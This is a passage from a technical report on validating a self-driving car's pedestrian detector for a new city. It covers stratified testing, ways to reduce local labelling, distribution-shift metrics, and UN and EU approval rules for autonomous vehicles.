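The claim as a whole fails, because the rate for the centre on rainy nights is 12.5%. The company should report that figure next to the 2.6%. The outer districts also fail on rainy nights, because although their measured rate is exactly 10%, the upper bound is about 15%.

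The company could still operate in the other conditions if it had announced before the test that it would drop any stratum that failed. This rule requires stricter bounds, because each of the eight strata has about a 5% chance of passing by luck if its true rate is just over the limit. Testing each one at 99.4% confidence keeps the total risk of such a pass to 5%. The remaining six strata still pass, although dry nights in the centre only just do so, with an upper bound of 9.6%. The company can then claim an unflagged miss rate of 2.4% for 94% of its planned driving, provided the cars can recognise rain at night and stop operating.

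Oversampling made the citywide figure less precise. Its standard error is 0.46 points, compared with about 0.32 if the drives had followed the plan. This loss of precision is acceptable because oversampling revealed the rainy-night problem, which a proportional sample might have left in doubt.

The sample is still too small to support separate claims about small groups. If 3% of the pedestrians are children, it includes only about 72 of them. Extra drives near schools at the start and end of the school day could record more children and form a ninth stratum with its own weight. If 1% of the pedestrians use wheelchairs, the sample includes only about 24 of them, so a claim about wheelchair users would need staged crossings or much more footage.

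Skipping a step weakens a particular part of the claim.

| Skipped step | What the company can no longer claim |
|---|---|
| Random routes | that the result describes Norhaven, rather than the streets the drivers chose |
| Oversampling | that every stratum meets the 10% limit |
| Weighting | the citywide rate |
| Freezing the thresholds | that the rate will hold on new footage, since someone may have tuned the thresholds to the test |
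| Searching for people without the detector's help | a true miss rate, because people whom both the detector and the annotators overlook drop out of the count |
| Treating each drive as a cluster | 95% confidence, because the error bars are too narrow |
| Limiting alarm time | that the alarm is useful, since one that is always on flags every miss |

Even a complete pass would support a claim about Norhaven alone.

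### Using fewer local labels

Several methods promise to reduce the labelling, but none has been shown to predict a detector's miss rate in an unseen city.

The test that takes the least work uses the detector's own confidence. If the detector draws 1,000 boxes with a well-calibrated average confidence of 0.8, about 800 of them are correct. But calibration can drift in a new city, and the calculation does not measure recall. Alarms trained on a detector's past mistakes are no substitute, because the ones Yatbaz and colleagues tested often failed on a new dataset.

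Automatic estimates are more useful when combined with a random sample of human labels. Suppose an automatic labeller puts Norhaven's miss rate at 6% over all 500 drives. People label 100 of those drives, chosen at random, and find a miss rate of 8%, while the automatic figure for the same 100 drives is 5%. Adding the 3-point difference to the original 6% gives a corrected estimate of 9% for the city. The automatic labeller can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate, because the human labels measure its error.

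How many human-labelled drives this correction saves depends on how strongly the results from human and automatic labels correlate across drives. With a correlation of 0.7 and plenty of automatically labelled video, the best version of the correction has about half the variance of an estimate from human labels alone (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), so the company would need about half as many human-labelled drives. With a correlation of 0.3, it would need only 9% fewer.

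Another approach measures how far new images are from the training images, on the assumption that accuracy falls as the distance grows. Sikar and Garcez (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, using a network that steers a car in a simple simulator. They brightened or darkened every pixel by up to 120 steps on a 255-step scale and measured how much the images' brightness distributions still overlapped. The network steered well with a shift of 40, was at its limit at 80 and failed at 120. They propose handing control to a person once the distance passes a threshold found this way.

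The overlap was noisy even in the simulator. Two pairs of frames from the same road had overlaps of 0.83 and 0.80 before any change. Brightening by 40 steps reduced the overlap to 0.63 for one pair and 0.37 for the other. Brightness also has little to do with many of the dangers in a new city. For example, a child stepping out between parked cars would hardly change the distribution.

Distances designed for a particular cause of shift may work better. Bader and colleagues built one for camera changes, and it ranked losses fairly well for most of their detectors, though only in simulation.

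In a 2023 study of vehicle datasets, Becker and colleagues instead added an output to the detector that predicts which training collection each detected vehicle most resembles. They used it to remove less useful training data and reached similar accuracy with a much smaller set. The company could use such scores to find existing footage that resembles Norhaven. It can't use them to estimate a miss rate, because the detector produces them only for vehicles it finds.

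The most readable way to compare two cities is to describe their differences in words. The method that Truetsch and colleagues adapted for driving data cuts out each object and marks it with a red box. A model that handles both images and text then compares 20 random cut-outs from each city and suggests ten differences, and repeats this twice with new samples. A second model checks every suggestion against all the cut-outs and ranks the suggestions. On the two parts of their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, that use real driving images, the top suggestion scored 0.56 and 0.64 on average, where 1 is a correct description and 0.5 a partly correct one. The best of the top five suggestions scored about 0.8.

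They also compared pedestrians in Singapore's Queenstown district with those in Boston's Seaport. Labels or public statistics supported all eight top suggestions, five of which concerned construction work. An engineer taking a Boston detector to Singapore could therefore add a stratum for streets near building sites.

Rare differences are much harder to find. Accuracy stayed about the same until unrelated images made up half of each set, then fell quickly. In nuImages, a collection of still images related to nuScenes, only 42 of 784,444 labelled vehicles are ambulances, and none of the methods could reliably describe differences anywhere near that rare. An empty list of differences would therefore be poor evidence that two cities are alike. Truetsch and colleagues didn't test whether the differences they found lower a detector's score, so the descriptions can help a team choose where to film,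 but the team still has to film there.

### What UN and EU rules require

The United Nations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules require manufacturers to have their safety management audited, show that their test environments are credible, and keep monitoring vehicles on the road (UN News, 2026).

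The rules centre on a safety case, which the law firm Sidley describes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. Session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafts relied more on this argument, safety management and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Manufacturers therefore have a lot of freedom to choose their evidence.

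The clauses closest to a local testing requirement concern coverage, or how fully the tests represent the conditions the vehicle will meet. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes them from UN Regulation 185, the version for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The tests must reasonably cover "foreseeable operating conditions and events in the intended area of operation", and the manufacturer must explain the methods, metrics and targets behind its coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in a strict interpretation.

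Under these clauses, a company would find it hard to ignore rainy nights in Norhaven. The clauses don't clearly require labelled video from the city, because assessors judge simulation, track tests and road tests together. A company could argue that evidence from rainy nights elsewhere, plus a simulation of Norhaven's streets, provides reasonable coverage. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a guidance document on how to apply the rules, including what evidence they call for, was listed for a UN session in November 2026. It could settle how much local evidence is enough.

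The UN also adopted a parallel technical regulation meant for other certification systems. In January 2026, the US road safety agency NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft, partly to inform any future US action. The request did not itself require testing in each US city.

The European Union's approval rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), let the manufacturer set the operating domain, which can include limits on geography, weather and time of day. The vehicle must recognise when it reaches those limits and come to a safe stop. Applicants must describe the countries or areas of operation and report the uncertainty of their test results. The manufacturer must also control hazards such as missed detections, even when no component has failed.

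Physical tests can take place in the operating domain or at a facility that replicates it. Approval can't rest on simulation alone. Tests of road layouts and national traffic rules happen on public roads, but the basic tests for avoiding pedestrians happen on a track, with a dummy that crosses at 5 km/h. The manufacturer has to satisfy the authority that the vehicle remains under safe control in untested conditions. A detector could therefore gain approval for Norhaven without anyone measuring its miss rate there. Kidd and Spivey's night-time braking results show why a track test with one standard dummy may not be enough.

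An earlier draft of the application form (European Commission, 2021) came slightly closer to requiring local evidence. It had a field for the specific areas where the system had been assessed against local traffic rules, which the adopted form lacks. But even that field covered only traffic rules, and a car that obeys them all can still fail to detect pedestrians.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift the EU's limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with cars that park themselves. In tests that include ramps and bends, these systems must stop for a "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and which is defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A pass means little unless the reader knows how small that object was, as with the minimum box size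 in a label policy.

Among industry standards, ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. The EU rules require assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. The standards guide how a company builds its safety argument, but they don't set a maximum miss rate for a detector in a particular city.

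### Whether every new city needs its own test

The question is becoming more pressing as robotaxi services grow. The International Energy Agency forecasts up to three million robotaxis by 2035, according to The Straits Times. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had cars in 15 US cities by August 2026.

A company with that many cities could argue that another full test is mostly unnecessary. Its cars carry the same sensors everywhere, which removes one of the main causes of large performance drops between datasets. Its training data covers many streets and climates. And if it has measured the same detector in 15 cities, it can forecast the miss rate in the next one. If the miss rates in those cities had a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a 95% prediction interval would extend only 2.2 points either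 side of their mean.

This is a good argument for a smaller test, but it depends on the company having tested the earlier cities properly and on the new city resembling them. Results from fifteen dry American cities would be weak evidence of how the detector performs on Norhaven's rainy nights, or in a country where auto-rickshaws are common. A software update also weakens the forecast, because the earlier results then come from a different detector.

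Testing every city can reveal failures concentrated in conditions that a company didn't think to look for. A citywide average would hide Norhaven's 12.5%, and a forecast based on other cities' averages could miss it. The alarm needs local testing too, since it may fail in a new place even if the detector doesn't. But repeating all 500 drives for a neighbouring suburb with the same roads and weather would probably teach the company little.

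A sensible compromise is to use evidence from earlier cities to set the size of the local test, but never to skip it. The company could first run a small random sample, concentrated on the strata that differ most from the earlier cities, and run the full test if the results fall outside the forecast. Passing the small sample would support only the citywide forecast, and the detector's performance in strata with few encounters would remain unproven.

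Crash records can't fill this gap, because a robotaxi's crash rate depends on all its sensors, its maps, its planning software and the behaviour of other drivers. Lidar may compensate for a poor camera detector, and a car with an excellent detector may still crash because it makes the wrong manoeuvre. The Star describes Waymo's cars as meeting unexpected situations that they have "no script to handle", which can happen even when a car has identified every object correctly.

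Crash records also build up slowly in a new city. The EU rules suggest a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. Showing that a fleet meets this target would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 41 years for 100 cars driving 20 hours a day. A detector test takes only weeks because it counts missed pedestrians, which are much more common than crashes.

The most useful evidence on this disagreement would be miss rates from many cities, measured with one detector, one camera setup and one label policy. The ACCIDENT benchmark's *Out-of-distribution* track, a new test for a related task, is meant to isolate the effect of geography. It trains models on 454 crash videos from outside the United States and tests them on 1,573 American ones. The organisers kept the split similar in size to their ordinary one so that a drop in score would mainly reflect the change of place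 rather than the amount of data. However, the models have to find and classify collisions, not detect every road user, and the track had no scored entries as of June 2026.
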